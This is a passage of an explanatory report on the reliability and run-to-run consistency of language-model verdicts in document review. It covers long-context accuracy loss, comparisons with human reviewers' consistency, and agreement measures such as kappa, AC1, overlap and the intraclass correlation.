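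Showing that a term is absent is harder still, because it requires checking the whole file, whereas one passage can show that a term is present. There is also no passage to quote as evidence of an absence. Suzuki's prompt required an empty list of evidence with "Cannot determine", so an expert checking that verdict would have had no passage to look up.

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested both abilities. Roig filled a database with invented facts and used templates to generate documents from it, so the right answers were known in advance. Some questions concerned one document, some required facts from several, and some asked about people, things or details that did not appear in the documents. The study used 172 billion tokens, almost all input, and covered 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

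Of these, 26 models could handle both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Their accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points from the shorter length to the longer one. GLM 4.7 lost only 3.2 points, while Llama 3.3 70B lost 28.3. Only one model improved, a very small one that got most answers wrong at both lengths.

A model that lost little at one length could lose much more at the next. Roig also tested 11 models at 200,000 tokens. GLM 4.7, which had lost the least at 128,000, fell from 83 to 57 percent, and GLM 4.6 fell from 86 to 38 percent. Both models officially support inputs of this length.

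Performance fell more on combining facts than on finding them. As the collection grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B lost about 11 points on questions about a single document and 32 points on questions that required several. Part of this difference arises because a larger collection can also contain more facts to count or compare. The same would be true of a real file, but the 32-point drop does not measure the effect of length alone.

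When asked about information missing from the text, the best model, GLM 4.5, invented an answer 1.2 percent of the time at 32,000 tokens. At 200,000 tokens, every model tested invented answers more than 10 percent of the time, even at its best temperature setting. GLM 4.6's rate rose from 7 to 70 percent.

These models are older and mostly weaker than the best ones now available, so the percentages are a poor guide to current commercial systems. Roig's distinction between finding a fact and recognizing its absence is more likely to apply to newer models. Llama 3.1 70B answered 90 percent of the single-document questions correctly at 32,000 tokens, yet invented answers to about half of the questions about missing information. This weakness would not have shown up in a test limited to facts in the file.

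Agents decide for themselves what to open and read, which gives them another way to fail. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) gave agents office tasks, such as collecting all of a student's final exams from course pages and emails, and increased the amount of material from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens while keeping the instructions the same. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96 percent of the tasks at the shortest length and 15 percent at the longest.

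As in Roig's study, more material also meant more work, and Opus could accept only 200,000 tokens, so part of the text was cut off in the longest tasks. But Zeng and colleagues also noticed that the number of searches and other tool calls hardly increased beyond about 96,000 tokens, although there was much more to read. An agent that stops early may report that a document is missing only because it hasn't opened it.

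### Whole annual reports and whole contracts

Financial filings offer a realistic example of models performing worse as their input gets longer. US public companies file an annual report called a 10-K, which contains many similar tables for different years and parts of the business. *DEEPCHART* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on extracting figures from these filings, calculating new quantities and drawing a chart.

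The input came in three versions. The shortest contained only the tables with the required figures, the second added 20 lines of text above and below each table, and the third contained the complete filings. The table gives the average F1 score for extracting the right figures, this time on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Input | All eight models | Four proprietary models | Four open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
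| Required tables only | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Tables with nearby text | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Complete filings | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

A little surrounding text barely lowered the average score, but complete filings cut it by more than half. Gemini 3 Pro fell only from 0.50 to 0.44, while GPT-5.2 fell from 0.41 to 0.18. The models already did poorly at this task when given only the tables.

Tang and colleagues suggest two explanations. Some filings may have been too long for the models, so the software cut off the tables they needed. This might explain why the open-weight models failed almost completely. Alternatively, the models may have received the right tables but failed to pick them out from the others. The results do not distinguish between these explanations. The last row also comes from only 50 requests, because complete filings are expensive to process.

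They also ran a similar test on scientific papers. The average extraction score fell from 0.69 when the models received only the experimental data to 0.60 when they also received the paper's full text. The loss was smaller than with complete filings, perhaps because a paper is shorter and has fewer tables that resemble the right one.

Many financial and regulatory verdicts depend on extracting figures, although extracting them for a chart is a different task from giving a verdict. A model cannot decide whether a company met a debt limit if it takes the debt from the wrong year.

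There is no equally direct evidence here for contracts. Zhang and colleagues' study of non-disclosure agreements changed the questions in the request but not the length of the agreement. It does show that models have difficulty recognizing when a contract doesn't mention something, even without a long file. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, did much worse on statements that the contract did not mention than on those it supported. To test the effect of length, a study would need to place the same clause, or the same omission, in contracts of different lengths.

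### Wrong more often, or different every time?

Accuracy can fall without verdicts becoming less stable. Suppose a model judges 100 items with two possible verdicts and is right 80 percent of the time. If it is always right on the same 80 items and always wrong on the other 20, two runs would never disagree. But two runs would disagree on about 32 percent of items (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) if the model had an 80 percent chance of being right on each one.

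A longer file could make a verdict more repeatable but less accurate. If a model judged an item correctly in 60 percent of runs with a short file and in 5 percent with a long one, the chance that two runs disagree would fall from 48 to 9.5 percent, because the model would make the same mistake in nearly every run with the long file.

Jev's errors in the middle of a text may be persistent, meaning that it would make the same mistake if asked again. Jev hardly ever changed its verdict when Zhang and colleagues repeated an identical request. If it was equally steady on the BABILong questions, repeating them would not have revealed most of its mistakes. Duan and colleagues did not test this.

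Long inputs can also leave a reviewer with no verdict. Roig found that some models started repeating themselves endlessly. This hardly ever happened at 32,000 tokens but became common for some models at 128,000 and 200,000. It was usually most frequent at temperature 0, where the rate was up to 48 times as high as at temperature 1. Someone who sets the temperature to 0 to get steadier verdicts on a long file could therefore get more failed runs.

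### Suzuki's requests by length

The most direct evidence on length and repeatability comes from Suzuki, whose 70 requests fall into three groups. The 20 short requests, of 12,000 to 47,000 characters, each contained one summary document about the device. The 40 medium requests, of 31,000 to 119,000 characters, contained all the public documents about it. The 10 long requests added summaries of other glucose meters and were about 500,000 characters long.

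The table gives the pairwise disagreement on the verdict over all ten runs.

| Model | Route | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google's own | 0% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google Agent Platform | 0% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google's own | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google Agent Platform | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic's own | 4.6% | 1.3% | 4.7% |
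| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Amazon Bedrock | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic's own | 6.1% | 10.1% | 3.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Amazon Bedrock | 3.3% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic's own | 10.7% | 5.2% | 21.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Amazon Bedrock | 7.0% | 8.4% | 19.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own | 4.2% | 6.6% | 3.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Microsoft Azure | 3.6% | 8.9% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI's own | 3.0% | 14.2% | 13.8% |
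| GPT-6 Luna | Microsoft Azure | 3.0% | 19.2% | 6.0% |
| Average | | 3.5% | 6.5% | 5.2% |

Disagreement did not rise steadily with length. From the short requests to the long ones, it rose in five deployments, fell in five and stayed at zero in four. Most models gave fairly stable verdicts on the long requests, even though the extra documents acted as distractors by describing the same kind of device.

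Claude Haiku 5.5 may be an exception. Its verdicts disagreed about 20 percent of the time on the long requests through both routes, compared with 5 to 11 percent on the other requests. But both routes received the same ten requests, so a few difficult items could explain the whole increase. A single request whose ten runs split evenly between two verdicts adds 5.6 points to the figure.

The groups differed in their devices and requirements as well as in length. The short requests may often have lacked the relevant evidence, because they contained a different document from the FDA decision summary that Suzuki used to choose the pairings. In those cases, "cannot determine" may have been an easy verdict to repeat.

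The quotations fit this explanation. On average, two runs quoted different text 7 percent of the time with short requests, 25 percent with medium ones and 20 percent with long ones. A model that returns "Cannot determine" without any evidence has no quotations to vary. Once the file contained all the documents about the device, making it several times longer did not increase the variation.

### Short requests that still vary

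Suzuki also tested whether much shorter requests would make the verdicts stable. For each of the 49 device-requirement pairs, the models received only the six passages that the search step in the company's pipeline had selected from the device's documents. All 14 deployments judged each request five times on each of two days.

A verdict can vary even without a long file. On the first day, nine of the 14 changed their verdict on at least one request. Claude Opus 5.5 changed four verdicts through Anthropic's interface and two through Amazon, and GPT-6 Luna changed seven on each of its routes.

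Shorter requests seemed to make some models' verdicts more consistent. Opus's pairwise disagreement through Anthropic's interface was 3.3 percent with the six passages, compared with 8.1 percent on the first day of the main experiment. But the passages it cited changed on 22 of the 49 requests (45 percent), compared with 23 of 70 (33 percent) in the main experiment.

Luna's results suggest that the content of a request matters more than its length. Its verdicts disagreed with each other 7 to 8 percent of the time when it was given the six passages, but only 3 percent of the time on the "short" requests, which were longer than the six-passage ones. The search step could choose from all the documents about the device, so the six passages were more likely to include evidence that the model had to weigh. With so few requests, the difference could also be chance.

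None of these experiments shows whether a verdict changes between runs more often when the evidence is deep in the file. Suzuki repeated every request but did not vary the position of the evidence. Chroma, Li and colleagues, and Duan and colleagues varied the position but measured accuracy, not consistency. In the screening study, GPT-5.4 missed more eligible papers when it received all 1,131 abstracts in one file, but the researchers ran that file only once, so we don't know whether it would miss the same papers again.

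Existing data could partly show whether verdicts change more often in longer files. Roig ran every configuration eight times and is releasing the raw outputs, so another researcher could count how many answers changed between runs at each of the three lengths. Measuring the effect of depth would require a new experiment that puts the same passage at several points in the same file and submits each version repeatedly.

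## Are human reviewers more consistent?

The human equivalent of running one model twice is one person judging the same file twice, and people agree with themselves more often than with each other. Two people reviewing the same material often disagree more than two runs of one model do, but two people are better compared with two different models.

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein separate three kinds of variation in *Noise* (2021), reviewed in strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. Level noise arises because some people are stricter than others on average, and pattern noise because people respond differently to particular cases. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgment from one time to another, and only this kind corresponds to repeated runs of a model.

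Even then the match is imperfect, because a person, unlike a model, may remember the first verdict. A long gap between reviews makes that less likely, but it also gives the person time to learn something or change their mind.

### The same expert twice

In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over the documents that are "responsive" to the other side's request, and reviewers search the files for them. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, collect figures on how well such reviews agree. They measure agreement by overlap, which is the number of documents that both reviews label responsive divided by the number that at least one review labels responsive.

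When one state archivist judged the same documents at different times, the overlap between the judgments was 0.806 on which documents fell under a legal hold, 0.642 on which were restricted records and 0.602 on which were public records. Overlap between different professional reviewers ranged from 0.158 to 0.350.

Medical studies also find that people are more consistent with themselves than with each other. Elmore and colleagues tested 187 US pathologists on skin biopsies that ranged from harmless moles to invasive melanoma. *Concordance and Reproducibility of Melanoma Staging* describes how each pathologist read the same glass slides twice, at least eight months apart. According to *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists*, a pathologist's two readings agreed 67 percent of the time, and readings by different pathologists agreed 55 percent of the time.

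Pathologists can be much more consistent on a narrower question. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, they judged whether the level of a protein in a tumor sample was above a cutoff, then judged the same samples again on a second day. They changed their verdict in 4.1 percent of 4,441 pairs of readings at one cutoff and 8.6 percent at another. Those rates are similar to the pairwise disagreement of several current models, but these pathologists were on a training course, had only two possible verdicts and may have remembered some of the 15 samples.

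### Different experts, same cases

In a noise audit, an organization gives the same cases to several professionals and measures how far their judgments differ. *Noise* describes one at an insurance company. According to strategy+business, the median difference was 55 percent between underwriters' prices for identical policies and 43 percent between claims adjusters' payouts for identical claims. When 828 executives in various industries were asked how much variation they expected in expert judgments, the median answer was 10 percent.

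In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025), eight expert pathologists independently diagnosed 792 suspicious skin lesions as invasive melanoma, non-invasive melanoma, a mole or something else. All eight agreed on 53.5 percent of the lesions. The split of votes implies that two pathologists picked at random would disagree on about one lesion in five. Disagreement was most common on non-invasive melanoma, where all eight agreed on only 10 of 73 lesions.

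NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. In 2014, the committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9 percent (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). In 2021, they disagreed on 203 of 882, or 23.0 percent (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Of the papers accepted by at least one committee, both accepted 34 percent in 2014 and 33 percent in 2021.

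The two committees disagreed on 23.0 percent of papers in 2021, compared with the 35.1 percent expected if they had accepted papers at random at the same rate. The 23.0 percent figure slightly understates disagreement because it counts as agreements 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Without those papers, the rate is 26.6 percent. Many papers were close calls, and the rate fell to 16.0 percent when Beygelzimer and colleagues did not count disagreements on papers that an area chair had marked as borderline. Still, on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

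Cortes and Lawrence trace much of the disagreement to individual opinion. They model each reviewer's score as

score = f + b + ε

where f is the part of the score that all reviewers of the paper share, b is the reviewer's general severity or leniency, and ε is the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The estimated variances are 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once severity is removed, about half of the variation in scores is therefore opinion that other reviewers don't share. In the vocabulary of *Noise*, b is level noise and ε is a mixture of pattern and occasion noise. Nobody can separate those two without asking reviewers to score the same paper again.

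### People and a model on the same task

*From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026) measured the consistency of both people and a model on the same kind of work. Two experts with doctorates in tax law and the model DeepSeek V3 read Italian tax-court judgments and listed the legal issues that each court had decided, along with the laws and earlier cases that mattered to each issue. The researchers then ran the model again with the same prompts, a temperature of zero and a fixed seed. The table gives the agreement as an F1 score, which is 100 when two lists are identical.

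| Comparison | Legal issues | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 88.1 | 97.1 |
| The model and one expert | 72.7–83.6 | 73.8–74.8 |
| Two runs of the model | 78.3 | 73.2 |

The model's two runs agreed with each other less than the two experts did, and no more than the model agreed with an expert. The runs shared no citations on 7 of the 63 issues that both found.

Chance could explain part of the gap on legal issues. The experts' figure comes from only 20 judgments and has an interval of 79.2 to 97.8, while the comparison of runs covers 50. The gap on citations is too large for chance to explain, but the method favored the experts. They had written the guidelines together and practiced on other judgments. They also listed citations for the same issues in the same words, whereas each run worded its own issues. Piccioli and colleagues also compared the runs before filtering out invented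 references, and the filtering would have raised the agreement.

The model is old, and the researchers chose it partly because it was cheap, so the result is weak evidence about current models. Neither expert annotated the same judgments twice, so the table also lacks the closest human counterpart to its last row. If tax lawyers resemble archivists and pathologists, each expert would probably have matched their own earlier annotations at least as well as they matched the other's.

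Cormack and Grossman reanalyzed a review of 45,004 documents about the opioid industry. The overlap between a senior expert and a team of junior lawyers was 0.322. The overlap between the expert and aiR, a commercial review tool based on generative AI, was 0.421 when only the tool's firmer labels counted as responsive and 0.275 when marginal ones also did. The tool therefore disagreed with the expert about as much as the junior lawyers did. Cormack and Grossman developed a competing method, so they had little reason to favor aiR. But they compared different reviewers, which doesn't show whether aiR would repeat its own verdicts.

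Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *APRES*, imitated the NeurIPS experiments with four older models from OpenAI and Google. They compared two runs of each model, and also compared different models. Most pairs disagreed less often than the human committees had, especially two runs of one model or two models from the same company. But some pairs of models from different companies disagreed more often than random decisions would have.

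Zhao and colleagues made 20,000 comparisons between pairs of papers, or about 15 per paper, combined the results into a ranking and accepted the top quarter. The resulting verdicts were steadier than single answers would be, because combining comparisons averages out some of the variation in individual answers. A NeurIPS committee also combines several opinions, but usually far fewer than 15.

### Why figures from different tasks are hard to compare

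The two GPT-5.4 passes through 1,131 abstracts had an overlap of 0.83 in the records they retained, slightly above the archivist's best result. But the model retained almost half of the records, and a high overlap is easier to reach when there are many positive verdicts, so this doesn't show that the model is more consistent than the archivist. If both passes had kept the same 100 records and still disagreed on 94 others, the overlap would have been 0.52.

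When positive verdicts are rare, reviewers can have low overlap even though they agree on most documents. The senior expert and the junior lawyers had an overlap of only 0.322, yet they gave the same label to about 90 percent of the documents in the expert's sample, because both rejected most of them.

The difficulty of the question matters at least as much as the choice of measure. Pathologists contradicted themselves in about 4 percent of readings on one question and 33 percent on another, a wider range than Suzuki found across fourteen commercial deployments on a single task. Eight pathologists were unanimous on 53.5 percent of skin lesions, while eight runs of Claude Opus 4.8 were unanimous on 91.1 percent of cases about incomplete reviews. The difference could come from the cases, or from comparing eight people with one model. A fair test would have several people and several models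 judge the same items twice, with the same permitted verdicts, but none of these studies did all of that.

### Is only human inconsistency predictable?

The National Law Review article on 1,000 repeated runs argues that human inconsistency tends to follow identifiable patterns tied to physical and psychological factors, while a model's inconsistency is random, with no discernible trigger. If that were right, a firm could plan for tired or lenient reviewers but not for an inconsistent model.

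The experiment can't fully support the claim about models. Each task went to the model in identical form every time, so no change in the request could have acted as a trigger. Researchers who do change the request find clear patterns. In the hiring audit, for example, all four models preferred the later resume. The direction of such effects varies with the model and the task, but a user can measure it.

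Human inconsistency is only partly predictable. In the article's example, judges' rulings correlate with their political views. That is a difference between judges, so it corresponds to a difference between models, not between runs of the same model. Similarly, individual pathologists on the melanoma panel diagnosed between 4.7 and 18.6 percent of the same lesions as non-invasive melanomas, so knowing who will read a slide helps to predict the diagnosis.

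When people change their own verdicts, the changes may follow no obvious pattern. At the higher cutoff in the protein study, pathologists switched from negative to positive 171 times and from positive to negative 207 times, close to what random variation would produce. In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman explains that noise is a statistical phenomenon and that nobody can identify it in a particular judgment. Nor can anyone identify it in a single model verdict.

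People and models both vary in ways that are partly predictable and partly seem random. The predictable part may be easier to find in a model, because a researcher can change one condition and repeat the request thousands of times without fatigue affecting the results.

### One reviewer for every file

A model that misunderstands a rule can misapply it to every file an organization has, while a person with the same misunderstanding will misapply it only to the files they review. Piccioli and colleagues used DeepSeek V3 to process 328,605 judgments for about $1,150. In a sample of 50 judgments, the model listed 29 references to general legal principles, and 20 were wrong, either because the judgment didn't mention the principle or because the concept wasn't a legal principle. At that rate, the whole collection would contain about 130,000 such errors.

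Not all of these errors are persistent, since different runs invent different references. But the tendency to mislabel principles would affect the whole collection. The researchers could also correct it centrally, by building a list of 182 accepted principles into their filter, which removed 29 of the 31 wrong references of all kinds in the sample. With a large team of people, they would have had to find and correct each person's misunderstandings separately.

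Variation between reviewers can also protect the people they judge. At NeurIPS in 2021, a paper that one committee rejected had a 14.9 percent chance of being accepted by the other, so the author of a good paper had some reason to try again elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence point out that when errors are unavoidable, variation may keep one type of paper from being rejected every time. If every conference or employer used the same model, an applicant it consistently underrated would be rejected everywhere. No second reviewer would disagree, so the organizations would also lose a sign that something was wrong.

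## Which numbers measure consistency, and what does each one hide?

No single number describes how consistent a set of verdicts is, because each measure counts something different. Two runs over the same 100 records can correctly score 94 percent on one common measure and below zero on another. The most useful measure depends on whether the model returns a label, a score or a selection of documents.

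### Counting items and counting pairs

The table shows five items that a model judged five times each, with S for Satisfied, N for Not satisfied and C for Cannot determine. Item 5 has the verdicts from the glucose-meter case. The other verdicts and all the right answers are invented.

| Item | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Pairwise disagreement | Right verdict | Runs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
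| 1 | S | S | S | S | S | 0 | S | 5 |
| 2 | S | S | C | S | S | 0.4 | S | 4 |
| 3 | N | C | N | N | C | 0.6 | C | 2 |
| 4 | N | N | N | N | N | 0 | S | 0 |
| 5 | C | C | S | N | C | 0.7 | C | 3 |

The simplest measure is the flip rate:

flip rate = items with more than one verdict / all items

The verdict changed on three of the five items, so the flip rate is 60 percent and the complete agreement rate is 40 percent. Neither figure distinguishes item 2, where one run differed, from item 5, where the model gave all three possible verdicts.

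Pairwise disagreement does distinguish them, because it compares every run with every other run. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, set out the formula that the statistician Joseph Fleiss used for the agreement on one item:

agreement = Σ n(n − 1) / (R(R − 1))

Here R is the number of runs, n is the number of runs that gave a particular verdict, and the sum is over all verdicts. Disagreement is 1 minus agreement. On item 2, four runs gave one verdict and one gave another, so agreement is (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) / (5 × 4) = 0.6 and disagreement is 0.4. Disagreement is 0.6 for the 3–2 split on item 3 and 0.7 for the three-way split on item 5. The average disagreement over the five items is 0.34, so two runs picked at random disagree about a third of the time.

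The flip rate rises with the number of runs, but pairwise disagreement does not. In the earlier example of an item with a 10 percent chance of the less likely verdict, the chance of seeing a difference rose from 18 percent after two runs to 65 percent after ten. The expected pairwise disagreement stays at 18 percent, and extra runs only make the estimate more precise.

Pairwise disagreement is an average, so it can't show whether every item varies a little or a few items vary a lot. Comparing it with the flip rate helps distinguish these cases, as it did for Claude Opus 5.5.

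Some researchers instead report the share of runs that match the most common verdict, which produces flattering figures. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), a study of whether models endorse their own answers when evaluating them, repeated 200 evaluations five times each. The average share was 0.960 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.900 for GPT-5, on about 15 cases each. But if a model choosing between two verdicts gave its usual one 90 percent of the time on every case, two runs would disagree 18 percent of the time. With five runs and two verdicts, the share can't fall below 0.6, even for a model that answers at random.

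### The kappa problem

Two runs can agree often by chance if one verdict is very common. If each run rejected 97 percent of records at random, the two would agree on about 94 percent of them. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance.

Cohen's kappa compares two raters. Its Pe is calculated by multiplying the two raters' shares for each verdict and adding the products. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters by pooling their verdicts, squaring each verdict's overall share and adding the squares. It suits repeated runs of one model, which are interchangeable, while Cohen's suits comparing two named conditions, such as two cloud platforms. Fleiss' kappa for the five items above is 0.48.

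The next table applies these measures to two invented screening tasks, each with 100 records and two runs.

| | Inclusions are rare | Inclusions are common |
|---|---|---|
| Both runs include | 0 | 47 |
| Both runs exclude | 94 | 47 |
| Only the first run includes | 3 | 3 |
| Only the second run includes | 3 | 3 |
| Agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 94.2% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.03 | 0.88 |
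| Gwet's AC1 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Overlap | 0 | 0.89 |

When each run includes only 3% of documents, chance agreement is 0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.9418. The actual agreement of 0.94 is slightly lower, so kappa is slightly negative.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox and often treat the low value as misleading. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends an alternative, such as Kilem Gwet's AC1, when one outcome makes up more than about 60 percent of cases. AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. If there are two possible verdicts and the share of inclusions, p, is the same in both runs, the estimate is 2p(1 − p), which is 5.8 percent when p is 3 percent. AC1 is then 0.94, almost the same as the raw agreement. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* reports the same behavior when two raters agree on only one of the two outcomes.

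Whether the low kappa is misleading depends on what the verdicts are for. In the rare-inclusion task, the runs agreed on 94 records to exclude but on none to include. That would be a serious failure for a literature review, and it shows up in kappa but not in AC1.

### Kappa in the ultrasound-report study

A medical study shows how far these measures can differ on real data. In *Comparative assessment of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 for structured ultrasound reporting* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had two models, both now old, turn 215 free-text reports on masses in or near the ovaries into structured reports. Each model processed every report three times, and radiologists graded the results for completeness and errors on a three-point scale.

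GPT-4's three runs all received the same grade on 84.2 percent of the reports, and DeepSeek-R1's did on 81.4 percent. Fleiss' kappa, weighted so that small differences count less than large ones, was −0.005 for GPT-4 and 0.138 for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers say the kappas are low because nearly all the outputs received the top grade, and they consider the raw agreement more clinically meaningful.

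That is reasonable, since GPT-4's reports were mostly good. But a kappa near zero still means that a flawed report from one run barely helped to predict whether another run on the same patient would be flawed. GPT-4's grades varied on 34 of the 215 reports, although only one report fell short of the top grade after a majority vote. At least 5 percent of its individual outputs must therefore have fallen short, compared with 0.5 percent of the final reports, and a hospital that ran the model once would get the higher error rate.

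The researchers also describe the reproducibility as excellent because at least two of the three runs agreed more than 90 percent of the time on every task. This test is lenient because, with three possible grades, at least two of three randomly graded runs would agree 78 percent of the time.

Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, warn that kappa values from different studies are not comparable, because they depend on how common each verdict is. The labels often used for kappa, such as "moderate" and "almost perfect", are also inappropriate for AC1. If all runs give all items one and the same verdict, kappa is undefined because its formula becomes zero divided by zero.

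Weighted kappa suits ordered verdicts, such as a risk scale from low to high, but it can hide many one-step changes. It is a poor fit when the labels include "Cannot determine", which has no natural place in the order.

### Overlap for selected documents

When the task is to pick a few documents out of many, the overlap from the previous section (also called the Jaccard index) is usually more useful than agreement:

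overlap = documents both runs select / documents at least one run selects

Overlap ignores the documents that both runs reject, so easy rejections cannot raise it. For the two GPT-5.4 screening passes, overlap and kappa were both 0.83. If the researchers had kept the 4,160 plainly irrelevant records and both passes had rejected them all, kappa would have risen to 0.90, but overlap would have stayed the same.

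Overlap does not show which run selected more documents. Cormack and Grossman found an overlap of 0.322 between the senior expert and the junior lawyers. The lawyers marked 66 percent of the expert's responsive documents as responsive, while the expert agreed with only 39 percent of theirs, so the lawyers had selected far more. The overlap could have been the same if both sides had selected similar numbers of documents. Reporting how many documents each run selected would reveal the difference.

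### Scores and the intraclass correlation

If a model scores essays or job applications, two runs that give 71 and 72 points nearly agree, but a flip rate would count them as different. The intraclass correlation (ICC) takes the size of the difference into account. Its basic form is

ICC = V(items) / (V(items) + V(runs))

where V(items) is the variance between the items' true average scores and V(runs) is the variance between runs of the same item. An ICC of 1 means that the scores never change between runs.

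Researchers can also calculate an ICC for the average of several runs, which divides V(runs) by the number of runs and gives a higher figure. Stadler and colleagues did this in their study of medical students' case summaries. The small model Mistral 7B had an ICC between 0.88 and 0.92 for the average of five runs, although its Fleiss' kappa was only 0.32 to 0.52. The corresponding ICC for a single run is about 0.59 to 0.70, which is the relevant figure for anyone who plans to score each summary once.

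The averaging probably explains much of the gap between the ICC and Fleiss' kappa. The ICC also treats a one-point change as a small error, while Fleiss' kappa counts it as a full disagreement. Stadler and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because the models' scoring scale is offset from the experts', but such an offset would not make a model disagree with itself.

The ICC also depends on how much the items differ. Suppose repeated scores for one application have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the standard deviation between applications is 15 points, the ICC is 225 / (225 + 25) = 0.9. On a shortlist of similar candidates, where the standard deviation between applications is only 5 points, the ICC falls to 0.5, even though repeated scores for each application vary as much as before.

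Some versions of the ICC measure only whether items keep their relative positions. If a model gave every applicant five points fewer on Tuesday than on Monday, such an ICC would be perfect, but applicants just above the pass mark on Monday would fail on Tuesday. Geijer and colleagues say that an ICC is impossible to interpret unless researchers state which version they used. When a score leads to a pass or a fail, the flip rate at the pass mark is easier to interpret.

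### Why a stable accuracy score does not show stable verdicts

As in the contract study, new mistakes can cancel out corrections and leave accuracy almost unchanged. If a model is right on 80 percent of the items in each of two runs, its verdicts may differ on anywhere from 0 to 40 percent of them. The difference reaches 40 percent if the model gets entirely different items wrong in each run.

*Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice exam* gives an example from an old model, GPT-3.5, which answered 202 of 335 questions correctly on its fourth attempt and 206 on its fifth. But it gave the same response both times on only 224 questions. Twenty-four answers changed from wrong to right, which implies that 20 changed from right to wrong and the rest switched between wrong answers.

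Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers: Evaluating LLM Reliability Beyond Accuracy*, found a similar pattern when they reworded questions without changing the meaning. GPT-4.1 answered 38.3 percent of one set of factual questions correctly in the original wording, and 38.4 percent when they scored each question by its most common result (correct, incorrect or not attempted) across all wordings. Yet the result varied between wordings for 29.7 percent of the questions.

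The variation hidden by overall scores can also be small. *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation* had a model identify topics for doctors to discuss with knee-replacement patients. Three runs had similar overall scores, which alone could not show how often the runs agreed on individual labels. They agreed with each other on 95.1 to 96.6 percent of 408 labels.

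Consistent correctness avoids the problem by following each item through all the runs:

consistent correctness = items right in every run / all items

In the five-item table, the model is right in 14 of 25 runs, an accuracy of 56 percent. It is right every time only on item 1, so its consistent correctness is 20 percent. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses the same measure for AI agents and sorts tasks into those an agent always, sometimes or never solves. The model in the table always solves item 1, sometimes solves items 2, 3 and 5, and never solves item 4.

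Consistent correctness falls as researchers add runs or conditions, so a figure means little without the number of runs and conditions behind it. The measure also doesn't separate changing verdicts from persistent errors. Researchers can separate them by reporting the share of items that were right at least once, which is 80 percent in the table.

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on analytical tasks, reports both shares over three attempts. For GPT-6 Astra, the two shares were equal on the "C-stop" tasks, so it got each task either right every time or wrong every time. On the "B-divert" tasks, 11 of the 13 agents failed every task at least once, and their failures tended to recur.

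### The same verdict for different reasons

A model's verdicts can score perfectly on all of these measures while its reasons change from run to run. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four older models judge 320 AI-written performance reviews and career statements against yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a review had at most 200 words. Each model judged every text 90 times at temperature zero and gave a justification each time.

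The verdicts agreed more than 99 percent of the time on average. On one criterion with 99.8 percent agreement, Fleiss' kappa was only 0.52, while AC1 was 0.996. To measure the reasons, Shergadwala extracted the core of each justification, which was a number, a quotation or an assertion. Software then grouped the ones with the same meaning, and Shergadwala calculated

reasoning stability = runs in the largest group / all runs

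For the 200-word limit, reasoning stability was 19 percent. The models gave different word counts for the same text, such as 185 in one run and 192 in another, but still nearly always reached the same verdict. Reasoning stability was 96 percent when they checked whether a review mentioned at least two projects, which they could quote directly.

Inconsistent word counts don't affect the verdict if the text is far below the limit, but they could change it if the text is close to the limit. Either way, most of the counts must be wrong, and an auditor who relied on the justification would have a false number in the record.

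The low figures for more subjective criteria are weaker evidence of a problem. Reasoning stability was 35 percent when the models judged whether a career statement was action-oriented, partly because they cited different words as examples, though several words can be equally good evidence of the same quality. Reasoning stability also tends to fall with more runs when the reasons vary widely. For the 200-word limit, it was 33 percent with five runs and 19 percent with 90.

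In document review, evidence is easier to compare than reasoning because a program can check whether two quotations come from the same place. In Suzuki's experiment, Claude Haiku 5.5, accessed through Anthropic's interface, varied both the passages it cited and the documents they came from on 32 of 70 requests within a day.

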